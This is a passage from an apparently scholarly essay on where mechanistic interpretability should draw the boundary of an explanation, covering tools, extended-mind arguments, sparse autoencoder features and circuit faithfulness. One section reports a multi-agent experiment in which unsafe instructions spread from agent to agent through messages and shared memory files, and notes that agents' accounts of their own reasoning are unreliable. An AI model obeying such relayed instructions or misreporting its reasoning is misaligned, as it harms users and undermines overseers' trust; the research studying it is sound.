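Once the boundary includes tools, a researcher can explain a failure by pointing to a bad search result, an outdated note or a wrong number in a request. For example, a researcher could see from a log of the run that the model had swapped two digits and asked for 1,243 × 5,678, but would have to study the model itself to explain why it swapped them.

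Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared explanations of single predictions with explanations of whole runs in *From Features to Actions*. For single predictions, they trained classifiers to recognise job adverts in information technology, and used two standard methods, SHAP and LIME, to score how much each word contributed. (These words are features in an older sense, unrelated to sparse autoencoders.) When they slightly altered the data, the ranking of words stayed much the same for the simpler classifier, with a rank correlation of 0.86, but changed more for a small neural network, with a correlation of 0.61.

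To study whole runs, the researchers recorded AI agents, which are systems that choose and carry out a series of actions with tools, on 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web-research tasks. Another language model, without access to the outcomes, checked each log for six kinds of fault. On the airline tasks, the fault most clearly associated with failure was losing track of the state of the task. The checker found it in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the others. Incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), perhaps because the agents could recover from such mistakes. Only two of the web runs succeeded, too few for a comparison.

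These results don't show that explaining whole runs works better in general, because the job adverts and the agent tasks involve different models and different kinds of question. To bring the approaches closer, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no entries, one for each fault, and applied SHAP to a classifier that predicted success from them. This produced a sensible ranking of the faults but could not show where a particular run had gone wrong, because the six entries did not record the order of events.

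The fault rates also show only a correlation, and the sample is small. They imply 31 successes on the airline tasks, while the paper's list of results gives 28. To show that losing track caused the failures, someone would have to do the equivalent of activation patching on the whole system, by correcting an agent's record halfway through a run and seeing whether the agent then succeeded.

### Several agents

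When several agents work together, what one agent writes becomes input to the next. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment called *Agents of Chaos*, in which six agents ran on separate virtual machines and could message each other. The agents kept their identities, routines and memories in text files that the system fed back to the models. These files could change during a run, so the agents' behaviour could change while the models' weights stayed the same. Unsafe instructions spread from one agent to another. A researcher might learn why an agent obeyed such an instruction by studying one model, but would have to follow the messages to explain how the instruction reached the whole group.

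Najarro and colleagues argue that groups of agents are unusually easy to inspect because they communicate in ordinary language. Researchers can read the messages, tool calls and shared files, edit them, and rerun the experiment. Najarro and colleagues also warn that what agents write about their own reasoning is unreliable unless other evidence supports it. The findings of Du and colleagues suggest that even with a complete and accurate log, researchers might not be able to tell which of its thousands of lines mattered.

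In their review *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) also argue that methods built for single models are inadequate for agentic systems, partly because a small error early in a plan can spread through the tasks that depend on it.

### The case for stopping at the model

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the advantages of studying a model alone. Researchers can observe every activation exactly, set any of them to any value, and repeat the experiment perfectly. The weights also stay fixed between runs, and findings about a model may apply to every system that uses it.

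Experiments on the whole system are harder to repeat than experiments on the model alone, because some tools don't always give the same results. A search engine may return different pages tomorrow, and another agent may give a different reply. Researchers can record the tools' results and play them back, but only as long as the model makes the same requests. If an ablation leads the model to search for something else, the recording contains no result for the new search. A calculator doesn't have these problems, because it can answer new requests and always gives the same answer to the same request.

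These are good reasons to begin with the model because they make experiments easier, but they don't determine where the mechanism ends. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of models, yet they call this focus a historical accident and think a similar approach to systems is conceivable.

They also explain what the narrower boundary misses: "Though models may think, only systems behave". Someone who asks why an assistant booked the wrong flight wants an explanation of something the system did. A feature inside the model may only point to a process outside it. In the calculator example, a feature might be active on every hard multiplication, and removing it might ruin the answers, even though it only prompts the model to use the calculator. A researcher who found this feature could easily conclude, wrongly, that it does the multiplying.

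### The calculator and the extended mind

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare some of these systems to an extended mind, an idea from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in the notebook. Inga, whose memory is healthy, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so we should count its contents among his beliefs. More generally, they argue that if we would call a process cognitive when it happens in the head, we should not refuse to call it cognitive just because it happens outside.

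The principle favours the wider boundary for the calculator, because an explanation of the model's answer would include the multiplication if the model had done it internally. But Clark and Chalmers also pointed out that Otto always has his notebook with him, can easily look things up in it, and trusts what he finds. A calculator would resemble the notebook if it were available in every conversation and the model used its results without checking them. The case for the wider boundary would be weaker if a user connected the calculator for a single question, or if the model checked its results.

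Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that being coupled to a process does not make something part of it. A mathematician's pencil may be essential to a calculation, but it would be odd to say the pencil is thinking. They also hold that cognition requires representations whose meaning does not derive from other people's conventions. The digits in a calculator stand for numbers only because people use them that way. Adams and Aizawa therefore regard the calculator as a tool used in a cognitive process rather than a part of it.

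That requirement may not distinguish the calculator from the model, because philosophers also disagree about whether a language model's representations have any meaning of their own. If the representations have none, neither the model nor the calculator is cognitive. The point about coupling holds either way, since the answer also depends on background conditions such as the electricity supply.

David Kaplan (2012), in *How to Demarcate the Boundaries of Cognition*, proposed settling such cases with experiments that test for mutual manipulability. The calculator passes because changing its result changes the system's answer, and asking about different numbers changes what it computes. The electricity supply doesn't pass, because cutting it off stops the answer but asking a different question leaves the supply unchanged. We can apply this test without deciding whether the calculator thinks.

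But Craver's original test also requires the component to be part of the whole being explained. The calculator is part of the system but not of the model, so the result depends on which of them we choose to explain. The later version avoids this because it is based on whether the component's activity lies causally between the input and the output, and the calculator's activity lies between the question and the answer whichever we choose.

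That version includes much more. If the system searches the web, the server that finds the page counts as part of the mechanism that produced the answer. The journalist who wrote the page last year does not, because a question asked today cannot change what she wrote. If the system instead emails an accountant and copies her reply, her calculations lie between the question and the answer, just as the calculator's did. They therefore count as part of the mechanism, although hardly anyone would call the accountant part of the software.

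## Whether explanations are relative to the boundary

Whether a calculator counts as part of the mechanism can depend on whether we want to explain the system or the model, and changing the prompts, the units or the baseline has similar effects inside a model. It is tempting to conclude that explanations are relative to the boundary, but someone who says so may be making any of three claims:

- Different boundaries pose different questions.
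- A single question can have several true answers, each in a different vocabulary.
- A single question can have conflicting answers, with no fact to decide between them.

Hardly anyone disputes the claim about questions. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mechanistic explanation is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. In GPT-2 small, one list of attention heads can correctly explain the model's right answers and a different list its errors.

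To illustrate the claim about vocabularies, suppose two researchers train sparse autoencoders on the same layer, where one activation is (3, 1). The first dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it describes the activation as 3 of one feature and 1 of the other. The second contains (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so it describes the activation as 2.83 and 1.41. The dictionaries share no features, but both reproduce the activation, and a simple formula converts either description into the other. Li and Subramani's results look more like a conflict, since addition seemed to have its own circuit among neurons but not among whole components. Both findings can be true as long as we specify which units each one refers to.

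Researchers use the word "feature" for neurons, directions, dictionary elements and parts of circuits. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes this to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis. If the claim about vocabularies is correct, some of that disagreement doesn't have to be settled in favor of one level.

Cases where answers conflict and no fact decides between them are harder to find. One candidate is the neuron that counts how many of its two inputs are 1, which we can read as "A or B" or as "A and B" depending on the cut-off. These labels disagree whenever exactly one input is 1. If later neurons use the count itself, without any cut-off, nothing in the network makes one label right and the other wrong. But the conflict arises because we are using a true-or-false label for something with three values, and we can avoid it by saying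 that the neuron counts.

### An argument from what makes a difference

The case for relativity rests on three premises:

1. An explanation of a behaviour cites what makes a difference to it.
2. What makes a difference depends on which variables we choose and what we hold fixed.
3. The network does not settle those choices.

If all three are true, what explains a behaviour depends on choices that the network leaves open.

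The premise that explanations cite differences has at least one exception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that we can always record a network's entire computation on one input, which amounts to a formal proof that this input produces this output. This record, which they call the straightforward explanation, leaves nothing out, so it doesn't select what matters. They consider it a poor explanation in most cases because it is neither concise nor illuminating. The premise therefore applies to explanations that leave something out, which include nearly all the ones people would want.

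A part can also make a difference without doing the job an experimenter attributes to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from research on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupted the birds' singing immediately. When experimenters permanently damaged the region instead, the birds lost some of their singing ability but later recovered it. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so it exaggerated what the region itself contributes. An explanation therefore has to specify what a part does as well as show that it matters.

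A simple example confirms the premise about variables. Suppose a network outputs the sum of two neurons, $n_1 = 2$ and $n_2 = 1$. Both neurons make a difference, because setting $n_1$ to zero lowers the output from 3 to 1 and setting $n_2$ to zero lowers it to 2. We can also describe the same layer by the sum $s = n_1 + n_2$ and the difference $d = n_1 - n_2$. In this description only $s$ makes a difference, because setting $d$ to zero while holding $s$ at 3 changes both neurons to 1.5 but leaves the output at 3.

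This kind of relativity is mild, because the choice of variables doesn't change the effect of an intervention. Setting $n_1$ to zero while holding $n_2$ fixed lowers the output by 2. In terms of sums and differences, the same change lowers $s$ from 3 to 1 and $d$ from 1 to −1, and the predicted output is the same. Both descriptions are correct, just as a train's speed relative to the platform and its speed relative to a passing car are both facts about the train.

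### What the network settles

The network clearly does not determine which behaviour to explain. Nothing in GPT-2 small makes identifying indirect objects more worth explaining than spelling, which fits Craver's perspectival view of mechanisms.

The choice of units depends more on the network itself. An MLP block applies a non-linear function to each of its neurons separately, so rotating the neurons' axes before that step would generally change the outputs. By contrast, we could rotate every vector in the residual stream, adjust all the weights that read from it or write to it, and get the same outputs on every prompt (setting aside some details of normalisation). The network's structure therefore singles out its MLP neurons, but not the individual coordinates of its residual stream. Neurons may still not be the best units for an explanation, since several features may share a neuron.

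The weights also rule out some variables. In Sutter and colleagues' invented model, a mixture of the gender neuron and the number direction appeared to control the verb, but inspecting the weights shows that only the number direction does. The premise is false if it means that the network places no limits on our choices.

Some researchers have tried to derive the units from the weights. *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), an interview on the podcast AXRP, describes a method that splits a network's parameters into components. The components must add up to the original parameters, each should be simple, and any one run should use as few as possible. Only the first requirement comes directly from the network, and many splits satisfy it. The researcher narrows the options by preferring simple components and few per run, and must also choose the inputs on which to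 count the components in use. Given these choices, the network determines which split fits best.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a way to separate what people choose from what the network determines. (The title refers to a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis found that a dead fish responded to photographs of people.) The researcher chooses a distribution $\mu$ of questions about the network, such as what it would output if a certain head were ablated. The researcher also chooses a set of permitted explanations and a measure of error, $D$. The score of an explanation $e$ is its average error:

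$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[\,D(q(M),\ S_e(q))\,\big],$$

where $q(M)$ is the true answer to question $q$ for the network $M$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that $e$ predicts. The paper denies that a network has a single correct explanation, but argues that finding the best one becomes an objective problem once the researcher has made these choices.

In the model with three parts, for example, suppose each permitted explanation is a single part, and its error is the share of wrong answers the model gives when only that part works normally.

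| Part | Mean baseline only | Mean and opposite input | Mean and zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| $h_3$ | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

$h_1$ and $h_2$ tie when the mean baseline is used alone. Adding tests that patch in values from the opposite input breaks the tie in favour of $h_1$, but adding tests that patch in zeros does not. Although the researcher chose the tests, the model determined every number in the table.

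Two explanations can tie without contradicting each other. Under the mean baseline, "$h_1$ is enough" and "$h_2$ is enough" are both true, and a contradiction arises only if someone calls $h_1$ or $h_2$ *the* circuit. *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all the tied explanations instead of picking one arbitrarily.

The premise is therefore true in a limited sense, because the network rules out some choices but leaves us more than one. That is enough to support the claims about questions and vocabularies, but not the claim that no fact could settle some conflicts. That claim requires the conflict to remain after we have made every choice, and none of the three premises implies that it would.

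### One underlying explanation

The opposing view is that a trained network already contains an explanation, regardless of what anyone asks about it. Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program, which a machine can run but people can hardly read. We normally assume that someone who reverse engineers such a program discovers how it works rather than inventing an explanation.

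Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this assumption into a theory. They hold that a network can handle new data because training has given it internal structure that reflects structure in the world. A long table could list a pendulum's position at every moment, but an equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce the table. A network that has learned the equivalent of the equation contains structure that an explanation can describe. They call the ideal explanation of a network's behaviour in terms of its learned structures the "ur-explanation", from the German prefix meaning "original". On this view, the explanation exists before researchers look for it.

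Their argument adapts a well-known defence of scientific realism, the view that successful theories are roughly true and describe real things. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply his reasoning twice:

1. Neural networks make accurate predictions about data they have not seen.
2. This would be a miracle if their internal representations did not correspond, at least roughly, to things in the world.
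3. We therefore have reason to think that such representations exist, and with them an ur-explanation.
4. If a researcher's explanation accurately predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations pass causal tests for being representations, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation did not resemble the ur-explanation.
5. A successful explanation is therefore probably close to the ur-explanation.

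This gives some reason to believe that there is something to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite this argument as their reason for saying that the ur-explanation is unique. Their summary of the argument includes uniqueness, but none of the steps establishes it. A different explanation could make the network's success equally unsurprising. Méloux and colleagues, for instance, found two algorithms for XOR that fitted the same network equally well.

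A successful prediction is surprising only if the explanation could easily have failed. Using their most flexible alignment maps, Sutter and colleagues matched even untrained models to an algorithm for choosing names, so a good match does not always need a deeper reason.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful to a model over a set of inputs to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the model's own. This definition might seem more likely to pick out a unique explanation than comparing only outputs, as Wang and colleagues did.

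An explanation can predict every activation correctly and still be wrong about what caused them. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, and a later neuron takes input from only one of them. An explanation that names the wrong neuron as the input predicts the same activations as one that names the right neuron. To tell the two explanations apart, we would have to inspect the weights or change one neuron without changing the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that an explanation's causal structure should match the model's, which would exclude the mistaken explanation, but matching activations doesn't guarantee that the causal structures match.

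The definition also depends on most of the choices that set a boundary. It requires a set of inputs, treats layers as the steps of the computation, and includes nothing outside the model. It doesn't require choosing a baseline or which units to keep, because it covers all the activations and involves no ablation. But it doesn't specify how to measure a close match. Suppose a layer's activation is (10, 1), and the sign of the second number determines the answer. One explanation predicts (10, −1) and another predicts (7, 1). Their squared errors are 4 and 9, so by that measure the explanation that gets the answer wrong is the closer match.

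Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that the layers are part of the network, not something the researcher chooses, and that they already defined the ur-explanation for a particular set of inputs. Both points are fair, but the second implies that a network has a separate ur-explanation for each set of inputs. That is compatible with the claim that changing the boundary changes the question.

### Precision, purpose and theory

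Relativists have their own reasons to doubt that an explanation can be complete in itself. In *Dmitry's Koan*, Dmitry Vaintrob (2025) writes that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". He considers two extremes, neither of which anyone wants. At one extreme is a table that predicts each word from the previous two or three. Measured by loss, the penalty for poor predictions, this table accounts for almost all of a large language model's advantage over an untrained one. For example, if training reduces the loss from 11 to 2 and the table alone achieves 3, the table accounts for eight of the nine points. Yet it writes much worse text than even a very early language model. At the other extreme, an explanation of exactly what the network does would have to include every bit of noise left over from training.

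Vaintrob sees a spectrum between memorising and generalising, with no obvious place for an explanation to stop. An intermediate option is to explain everything that helps the network make better predictions, but Vaintrob points out that a network can use its spare capacity to memorise individual training examples, each of which helps slightly. Explaining only what helps on new text excludes most of these, but not all. For example, fans may have posted the same line of obscure fiction on dozens of web pages, so that it occurs in both the training and test text. The network's memory of that line then helps on the test, although it is much less general than its knowledge of Paris.

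Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who believe in an underlying explanation, accept his point and add that precision also requires a measure, as the example of (10, 1) shows. They hold that the best explanation of a network depends on the values and theoretical assumptions of the person who wants it. Someone who needs a guarantee that a system is safe requires more precision than someone who only wants to steer it. A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features lie along straight lines and that few are active at once. Choosing the TopK design adds the assumption that a weakly active feature is rarely important.

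These assumptions affect what a researcher can find, but they don't ensure success. If no explanation of the permitted kind predicts the network well, the researcher learns that the assumption was poor. *The Dead Salmons* suggests testing the assumption of straight directions in this way. An explanation precise enough for steering also doesn't contradict a more detailed one precise enough for a guarantee. Precision, values and theory therefore support the claims about questions and vocabularies, but provide little evidence about conflicts that no fact can settle.

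Williams and colleagues go further in rejecting a single underlying structure. They favour explanatory pluralism, which accepts several overlapping models for different purposes. They would judge a way of dividing the network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. A division can still be bad by this standard, since interventions based on it can fail.

A more radical argument comes from research on how people use computers. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue that objects and their contexts arise through interaction. A piece of wood with a metal head is a hammer to us because we have the skill and the occasion to hammer. They also argue that features, circuits and graphs are simplified substitutes for a model, often built from the explainer's concepts, which readers can mistake for the model's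 own.

Pafla and colleagues conclude that a system is explainable if people can use it to check, predict and correct what happens, and that exposing its internals doesn't achieve this by itself. They illustrate this with a clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist on the same day. One system adds 1 point for an abnormal heart tracing, 1 for a raised level of the protein troponin and 0.5 for being over 65, and subtracts 1 if there is a clear cause outside the heart. A patient needs 2 points to be seen that day. A nurse with a patient on 1.5 can see that a raised troponin result would bring the score to 2.5. The clinic then switches to a chatbot, which gives reasons that sound sensible, but staff can't predict how a change in one test result would alter its advice.

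The example shows that an explanation can be accurate and still useless to the people who need it, but not that the facts depend on those people. Raised troponin adds 1 point whether or not anyone in the clinic understands the score. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas features with California features, the model output Sacramento. That would be hard to explain if the features were only a product of how researchers talk about the model. Pafla and colleagues limit their argument to open-ended chatbots in everyday use, and accept that simplified substitutes can be valuable for analysis and debugging.

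### What holds across boundaries

On a middle view, people choose the boundaries, but whatever stays the same across many of them is a fact about the network. Hu and colleagues come close to this view. They argue that every conclusion about a mechanism depends on how researchers measured it, and that researchers should treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. For example, someone who finds a neuron that responds to one variable should check whether the other neurons still carry that information without it, as they do in the brain's prefrontal cortex. Hu and colleagues also argue that researchers should look for what stays the same when conditions change, and they cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same across training, tasks and model sizes while different components carried it out.

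In another example, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeatedly trained sparse autoencoders from different random starting points, across several models, layers and dictionary sizes. The features that reappeared carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Most of the unstable features, which did not reappear, responded to rare, superficial properties of the text. But unstable features from different runs tended to lie in the same small regions of the activation space, just as the two dictionaries that describe (3, 1) use different directions in the same plane. That shared plane is a better candidate for a fact about the network than either pair of directions.

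Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data from known features. Training recovered the region that some of these features occupied, but not the individual features, and the ones it learned instead varied from run to run. A correct answer existed, but the method could not find it. So when a method produces several equally good answers, there may still be a fact that decides between them.

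Vaintrob's own proposal is also close to the middle position, despite his koan. He suggests making a network gradually worse, for instance by adding noise to its weights or going back to an earlier stage of training, and checking whether a result survives. In his replies to readers, he writes that the researcher has found a phenomenon if the result survives damage that was not designed with it in mind. He compares this to heating hydrogen gas until its molecules break up into atoms. But he doubts that networks separate as cleanly, because physical forces operate at very different temperatures, whereas most mechanisms in a network probably fade out gradually and together.

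One difficulty with the middle position is that researchers must choose which boundaries to compare. If they include every possible alignment map, nearly any algorithm will fit under some of them, and if they include very destructive ablations, hardly any result will survive. Another difficulty is that a result can recur for reasons unrelated to what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons* describes a simple classifier that used an untrained language model's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones with some success, presumably because the activations preserve information about the words. So if a result that holds across many units and baselines is supposed to reflect training, it should also disappear when researchers scramble the weights.

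A result can be a fact even if it doesn't hold across many boundaries. For example, part $h_3$ matters under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, and the model determines both results. A result that does hold across boundaries has the advantage that we can state it without specifying the boundary.

### What each view predicts

The views lead to different expectations about future experiments:

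| View | Claims it needs | Evidence it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| One underlying explanation | None; it can accept different questions and vocabularies, but not conflicts without a deciding fact | Stricter tests eliminate rivals until the survivors are translations of each other |
| Relativity to precision, values and theory | Different questions and different vocabularies | The preferred explanation keeps changing with the purpose, even as methods improve |
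| Objects arise in interaction | Different vocabularies, and the further claim that the objects depend on use | People predict and correct a system better when an explanation fits their work than when it only describes the internals accurately |
| Facts are what hold across boundaries | Different questions and different vocabularies | Some results recur across units, baselines and training runs, and disappear when the weights are scrambled |
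| Conflicts without a deciding fact | All three, or at least the last | Contradictory explanations survive every possible test |

The existing evidence doesn't clearly favour a single underlying explanation. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, the number of rival explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network, but their interchange tests changed one variable at a time, and changing several together would exclude some of them. The recurring regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found fit the middle position well, but they also fit a single underlying explanation that present methods can only partly recover.

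A conflict that no fact can settle is the hardest kind to establish by experiment. Researchers can set any activation in a network to any value, so if two explanations predict different results for some intervention, a test can in principle decide between them. If they predict the same result for every intervention, it is difficult to say how they differ, apart from wording.

One possible exception is what a feature represents. Williams and colleagues ask what makes a representation stand for cats rather than cat-shaped things. Two researchers might agree about every input that activates a feature and every effect of removing it, but disagree about which of the two it represents. Philosophers have proposed that a representation's meaning depends on its relation to the environment, or on how the system uses it. If neither favours one label, the question may have no answer, even though the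 researchers agree about how the network computes its output.

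## How researchers justify a boundary

A result that holds across many boundaries needs little defence, but most published studies use only one, so researchers have to justify their choice. Some of their reasons concern the model, and others concern what people can read, can use or have the resources to study.

### Parts that the architecture supplies

One reason to divide a transformer into attention heads is that its designers built them as separate components. Olah makes a similar case for MLP neurons in an essay on interpretable bases, since the network's structure also singles them out. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) go further and require every valid mechanistic explanation to refer to real entities within the model.

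The architecture guarantees that these parts exist and that a researcher can change one while holding the others fixed, but not that the model organises a particular behaviour around them. Requiring real entities doesn't settle this either, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept entities that emerge from many smaller parts, such as a direction across a thousand neurons.

Hu and colleagues warn that researchers often assume that the network organises a behaviour at the level where their method worked. The evidence on single neurons is mixed. In some networks, how selectively a neuron responds is a poor guide to how much it matters for the task, while in others, changing an interpretable neuron changes the behaviour. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it at the levels just above and below. For example, someone who finds a pattern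 across a population should also check whether a few neurons are enough.

Their example from mouse research shows how such a test can move a boundary. Before a delayed movement, the activity of neurons in a motor region on both sides of the brain predicts what the mouse will do. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the earlier pattern. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not recover before the delay ended. The two sides are partly redundant, and one can restore the other. An analysis of one side alone could not have shown this, and might have suggested that each side maintains the plan by itself.

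Li and Subramani tested neighbouring levels in language models by comparing neurons with whole components, and got a different answer at each level. Hu and colleagues allow for this, since several levels may capture different parts of a mechanism. But they don't require an exhaustive search, so researchers still have to decide which levels count as neighbours.

### Scores that depend on the boundary

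Wang and colleagues defended their circuit partly by citing its faithfulness score of 87%. Such a score shows that a circuit is sufficient under the test's conditions, but not that it is the only sufficient one.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions to show which claims such evidence can support. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model refuses harmful requests. If certain activations predict refusals, she has found an association. If changing them changes how often the model refuses, she knows the effect of an intervention on the prompts she tested. To claim that the model would have refused one particular prompt if those activations had been different, she needs further assumptions about what else would have stayed the same. Circuit experiments usually measure the effects of interventions,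 yet researchers often describe the result as "the" circuit.

The paper examines 186 claims from 50 studies and finds that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. This was a pilot study, and the result depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may intend in a weak sense.

Using a score to defend a boundary can also be circular, because the test may assume that boundary. When Wang and colleagues tested their 26 heads, they kept the MLP blocks running in both the circuit and the full model, so the 87% score doesn't show whether it was reasonable to leave those blocks unexplained. The score is evidence about which heads to keep, because it could have come out low. To check another decision, a researcher has to vary it, as Zhang and colleagues did when they looked separately at the prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong.

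Asking the model fewer questions doesn't help single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that if at least one explanation answers every question exactly, dropping some questions leaves the set of perfect explanations the same or makes it larger. Researchers can narrow the set to one by permitting fewer explanations, but they should then report that restriction as an assumption rather than a finding.

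### Results that recur

Stability is a better reason for choosing a boundary when the repetitions differ in ways that could have changed the result. An algorithm that recurs across training and model sizes, like those Hu and colleagues cite, is less likely to be an accident of one model.

But results will also be stable if every repetition shares the same flaw. For instance, Li and Subramani's component circuits recurred across prompts but were not specific to a task. Different search methods can also agree because they use the same baseline.

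One safeguard is to repeat the whole analysis on networks with scrambled weights. Suppose a researcher finds a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.9 in a trained model, then runs the same search on 20 scrambled versions and finds no circuit that reaches 0.9. The trained model ranks first out of 21. If training made no difference, that would happen by chance 1 time in 21, or about 4.8%. With $B$ scrambled versions, the smallest probability the test can give is $1/(B+1)$.

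*The Dead Salmons* also suggests controls that take less compute because they don't require retraining the model, such as resetting a single block or randomly rotating the activations at one layer. These controls test different alternatives, so a researcher has to choose one that could have produced the same finding. Even then, outperforming the scrambled networks shows only that the result depends on what the model learned, and two incompatible circuits could both pass the test.

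### Features that people can read

Mueller and colleagues count readability in favour of learned features. Readability helps researchers form hypotheses and notice when one fails, but it doesn't show that the model uses what people read in a feature. Hu and colleagues give a parallel from human vision. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

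Researchers also reason in a circle when they defend a dictionary by its low reconstruction error and sparse activity. A sparse autoencoder is trained for those properties, so good scores mainly show that training worked. Reconstruction alone can't determine which features are the right ones, since a second dictionary can mix them and still reproduce the activation exactly, as one did with the activation (3, 1).

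The sparsity penalty rules out many such mixtures, but it can also favour the wrong dictionary, as it did when a "blue square" feature replaced separate features for colour and shape. *Causality is Key* recommends checking whether the data could distinguish the candidates. If topic and sentiment always change together in the example texts, a researcher would need other texts in which one changes without the other to separate them.

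### Short explanations and other virtues

Short explanations are easier to check and remember, but an explanation's length depends on what we count. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it.

These measures can rank two explanations of the same activation differently. Suppose one dictionary has 1,024 features and describes the activation with 15 of them, while another has 1,048,576 features and needs only 10. Naming a feature takes 10 bits in the small dictionary and 20 in the large one, so the explanations take 150 and 200 bits, not counting the features' strengths or the dictionaries themselves. The larger dictionary's explanation therefore uses fewer features but more bits. In earlier work, Ayonrinde and others replaced the usual count of active features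 with description length, and reported that this avoided unwanted splitting of features and gave a principled way to choose a dictionary's size.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat simplicity as one of several explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They wanted a way to choose between explanations, such as the incompatible mechanisms that two research teams had proposed for the same model. Their list of virtues combines ideas from Bayesian statistics, the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch, and the older view that explanations should appeal to general laws.

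Besides simplicity, they give most weight to two other virtues when choosing between explanations. A fruitful explanation predicts data that the researcher had not seen when devising it. A hard-to-vary explanation is one that nobody can improve with a small change. Formally, an explanation $E$ of data $x$ is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

$$\log P(x \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity. Suppose someone adds "except when the sentence contains a third name" to an explanation of GPT-2's behaviour. If this exception improves the fit by 10 units and adds 3 units of complexity, the original explanation was not hard to vary. If it improves the fit by only 1 unit, the exception isn't worth having.

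Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation connects several observations:

$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

For example, an explanation might specify that a model follows the same rule on every prompt, but not whether that rule is to pick the repeated name or the other one. For two prompts, each observed answer has a probability of 0.5. Because the rule is the same, both answers together also have a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. Co-explanation is then $\log_2(0.5/0.25)$, or 1 bit.

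Ayonrinde and Jaburi credit circuit methods with making testable causal claims, but criticise them for studying each circuit separately and rarely finding general laws. Their criticism is a reason to widen a boundary to cover several tasks, even when a narrower one gives a higher faithfulness score.

The virtues cannot justify every part of a boundary. Their formulas use data the researcher has already chosen, and a narrow set of prompts is easier to fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require a valid explanation to be about the model, not the system around it. An explanation that includes a calculator therefore fails before anyone considers its virtues, so the virtues can't justify leaving the calculator out. The virtues also don't always select one explanation within a boundary, as Méloux and colleagues found with simplicity.

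Compact proofs, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour, avoid some of the circularity. A researcher uses an explanation to write a program that proves a lower limit on the original model's accuracy. Suppose a model takes two numbers from 0 to 99. Running it on all 10,000 pairs gives its exact accuracy. An explanation that treats the numbers separately might let the researcher prove, with only 200 checks, that the accuracy is at least 95%. If the explanation is poor, the proof gets longer or the guaranteed accuracy falls, but the guarantee remains true. The researcher must still choose the inputs, and nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

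### Choosing a boundary for a task

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and began choosing methods by what they help people do. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with a real goal, such as detecting deception in future AI systems, and choosing a proxy task that can measure progress towards it today. By this standard, the right boundary is the one that serves the task. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda presented the change as a move towards problems that researchers can test on existing models.

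The team's own work on sparse autoencoders was part of the motivation. The team had spent much of 2024 measuring progress by how accurately dictionaries of a given sparsity reproduced a model's activity. Lower error was clearly better, but nobody could say how low it had to be or what a dictionary with that error could do. Practical tasks were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built from a few features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Dictionaries were more useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for.

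Google DeepMind asks researchers to validate a finding not only in interpretability's own terms. A feature's label and its effect on other features are weaker evidence than a predicted change in what the model does. This standard is a good way to avoid the circularity of judging a dictionary by its training objective.

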